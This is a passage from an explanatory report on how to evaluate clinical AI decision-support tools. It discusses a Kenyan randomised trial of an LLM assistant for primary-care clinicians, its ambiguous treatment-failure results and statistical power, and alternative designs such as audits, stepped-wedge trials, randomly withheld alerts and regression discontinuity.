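The second comparison began four days after the first ended. Agweyu and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics, assigning 52 to use the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. The sponsor, the non-profit PATH, had announced both calls beforehand in *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025).

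The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two doctors judged each reported event without seeing the clinician's group or the tool's advice. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

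The tool looks slightly harmful in the raw rates but helpful after adjustment, most likely because the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, the trial had 585 patients without the tool and 90 with it. At Zimmerman, it had 401 without and 1,088 with.

Suppose treatment failed for 1% of patients at Pipeline and 4% at Zimmerman without the tool, and the tool cut both rates by a quarter. The combined failure rate would be 2.2% without the tool and 2.8% with it. This is the same distortion as in the earlier example of hard and easy cases, and adjusting for clinic removes it. The 2025 study had less of this problem because Penda split the clinicians within each clinic.

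Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal. They report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because their statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. Across all the clinics, they estimate that the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 prevented to one caused.

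A panel of six family physicians reviewed 2,000 records and rated both the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and the treatment plan (1.71) as more appropriate when the clinician had the tool. These are ratios of the odds of a higher rating on a five-point scale, so they don't mean that 74% more diagnoses were right. Bilal Mateen, a senior author, calls the findings "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

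### Poor ratings or too small a trial?

Someone who distrusts record ratings can point out that patients did no better even though reviewers preferred the plans. Also, in the Nigerian study by Abaluck and colleagues, reviewers who read records saw improvements that the doctors who had examined the patients mostly didn't see. Clinicians' decisions in the Kenyan trial barely changed either, at least the specific decisions that were checked. Clinicians used antibiotics correctly for 42% of feverish patients with the tool and 46% without it. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults with the tool and 5.5% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

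The other reading is that the trial was too small. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from on-screen text. If the tool lowered the rate from 2% to 1.5%, a trial of this size had only about a one in three chance of finding a significant difference.

The researchers estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as hospitalisation and death. Only 31 patients in the trial were hospitalised or died, 14 with the tool and 17 without. Mateen told NPR that treatment failures are also too rare in primary care, and that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. That many patients would be enough to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1.75%, by the usual sample-size formula with the trial's allowance for clustering.

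Clinicians' earlier use of the tool could also have hidden a benefit. Many of them had probably taken part in the 2025 roll-out. If the trial allocated them afresh, about half of its control group had been using the tool until four days before the start. During the roll-out, clinicians with the tool had learned to avoid mistakes before it warned them, and they presumably retained some of what they had learned.

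Good care may also make the trial's measured outcome worse. In the 2025 study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines went on to seek care outside Penda, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. A patient who wanted an antibiotic and didn't get one may look for it elsewhere. If such patients also came back to Penda more often, better prescribing could have increased the number of failures counted in the trial.

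The two sets of results can be reconciled. Suppose the tool averted as many treatment errors in the trial as it had in 2025, about 72 per 1,000 visits. The trial's best estimate of five failures prevented per 1,000 would then mean one failure prevented for every 14 errors averted. That is plausible in clinics where most patients get better whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, another of the trial's authors, also says in the University of Birmingham article that many common conditions clear up without much help.

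The trial shows that a large benefit within 14 days is unlikely, and that nobody can estimate patient benefit from the ratings without knowing how many errors it takes to hurt someone. It doesn't show that the ratings were wrong, and it provides little evidence about benefits that take longer. If Njeri had sent the boy with the heart defect home, he could easily have gone two weeks without any event that the trial would have counted.

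The trial did find one small gain that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the notes. Antibiotic spending was about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, and the language model cost 4 cents per patient. The comparison leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the software.

### What an audit can support on its own

An audit can find hazards without a control group, as the audit of version 1 did. A trial may be worse at finding them. Agweyu and colleagues warn that their trial was too small to detect rare severe harms, and that similar rates in the two groups don't prove the tool is as safe as working without it.

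Audits can also show whether clinicians act on the advice, which they must do for it to help patients. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* reviewed 54 randomised trials and found a positive direction of effect in 74% of them, but the benefits varied widely. Among the 14 trials of prediction and decision support, those with neutral or mixed results often used alerts that interrupted clinicians and required a response. In one of these, the software found many more potentially missing diagnoses than usual practice did, but clinicians accepted few of its alerts and the quality of care did not measurably improve.

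The Kenyan auditors conceded that some of the changes they credited to the tool might have happened without it. In 2025, Penda logged alerts but hid them from some clinicians, and the results suggest how often this happens. Among clinicians who couldn't see the alerts, between 45% and 50% of visits started with a red alert, but only about 40% ended with one. Among clinicians who could see them, the share of visits that ended with a red alert fell to 20%. Without the hidden alerts, auditors would have credited the tool with the whole improvement.

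Finally, an audit can help researchers decide what to test and how large the trial should be. The audit of version 1 found that advice had removed or reduced a risk in 8% of consultations, or 80 per 1,000. The trial's planners hoped to prevent ten failures per 1,000. To meet that target if version 2 did about as well as version 1, one in eight of those improvements would have had to prevent a treatment failure within two weeks, even if the tool's bad advice did no harm. This was unlikely, because many of the risks were things like an unnecessary drug. Planners of the next trial could use this kind of calculation to choose a larger sample, sicker patients or a different outcome.

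An audit can't establish that patients benefit, no matter how many records the reviewers read. Lunde's census of cleared devices showed that few studies of any kind test whether patients benefit, and *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* found that only five of 11 studies reported any patient-level results.

### Designs between an audit and a full trial

A hospital that is introducing software anyway can often get a fair comparison at little extra cost. Most organisations can't train everyone on the same day, so they can randomise the order and use those still waiting as the control group. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial.

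*A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* describes how the University of Wisconsin's health system ran a trial of software that drafts notes from recorded consultations. The health system could not give the software to all its clinicians at once. It had already decided to buy the licences for ordinary use, so the trial added little risk and qualified for a faster ethics review.

The staggered start also helps separate the tool's effect from other changes over time. If every clinic gets the tool in October, an autumn wave of flu can make the tool look harmful. If a third of the clinics start in each of October, November and December, analysts can compare clinics with and without the tool in the same month, as well as each clinic with its own past. Doctors also accept this design more readily because every site eventually gets the tool, according to *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation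 in Resource-Limited Settings*, the protocol for a trial across Brazilian cities.

*Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* summarises a stepped-wedge trial in which Scott and colleagues tested an alert for septic shock. The rate of early sepsis treatment was 39.0% with visible alerts and 38.9% without them. The alerts had no material effect on shock or on how soon patients got antibiotics.

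The design is also weak when few sites take part. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes a trial in four Korean hospitals. Recruitment finished in March 2026, and the first results are expected to be submitted in 2027. If four hospitals switch one at a time, there are only 24 possible orders, so the most favourable pattern would turn up by luck about 4% of the time, even with thousands of patients per hospital.

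Researchers can answer a narrower question with far fewer patients by randomly withholding alerts. The software assesses everyone but shows clinicians only a random selection of the alerts it generates. Researchers then compare patients whose alerts were shown with patients whose alerts were withheld, leaving out the large majority who triggered no alert and whom the tool could not have affected.

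For example, suppose 10% of patients trigger an alert, and showing the alert lowers their risk of a bad outcome from 12% to 9%. The other 90% have a risk of 1% either way. A trial of all patients would compare a risk of 2.1% with one of 1.8% and would need about 67,000 people. A trial of only the patients who trigger an alert would need about 3,300, which a hospital would find among 33,000 patients. The reduction in trial size depends on alerts being fairly rare. It would be much smaller in Penda's clinics, where nearly half of visits started with a red alert.

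*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a trial that comes close to testing this. One hospital randomised 598 emergency patients with sepsis either to standard care or to a warning flag in their records and an automatic message to a pharmacist. Patients with the flag got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital instead of 22.5. The result is encouraging, but the pharmacist may have contributed as much to it as the software.

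Withholding alerts can bias a trial if the same clinicians see some alerts and not others. They may take the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well and be less careful than they would have been without the software, which would make the tool look better than it is. If they instead learn from the alerts they see, patients whose alerts are withheld also benefit, and the tool looks worse than it is.

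The more obvious objection is ethical. In the 2025 study, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician in the group without the tool. The software had generated several red alerts to examine the heart and lungs more closely, but the clinician couldn't see them because of the study's design. Penda's reviewers thought the alerts might have prevented the lapse if the clinician had seen and followed them. But an infant in the group with the tool also died, after the clinician missed or didn't act on alerts.

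Randomly hiding alerts is easiest to justify while nobody knows whether they help, and researchers can exempt the most urgent alerts from randomization. They would then learn nothing from the trial about the alerts most likely to save a life, but most of a hospital's doubts are about the other alerts.

Auditors can make some comparisons without randomisation, using records they already have. If a hospital acts on every risk score above a fixed threshold, patients just above and just below it should be nearly identical, except that staff responded only to those above. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation* describes a study by Gallo and colleagues of a deterioration score that prompts a nurse and a doctor to confer about the patient. Near the threshold, the prompt was associated with a rate of escalations in care that was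 10.4 percentage points lower.

The method fails if staff can push a score across the threshold, or if something else happens at the same threshold. It also provides little information about patients far from the threshold, who include the sickest. But it needs only the scores, the threshold and the outcomes, so auditors who plan to keep a snapshot should make sure it includes every patient's exact score, even when no alert sounded.
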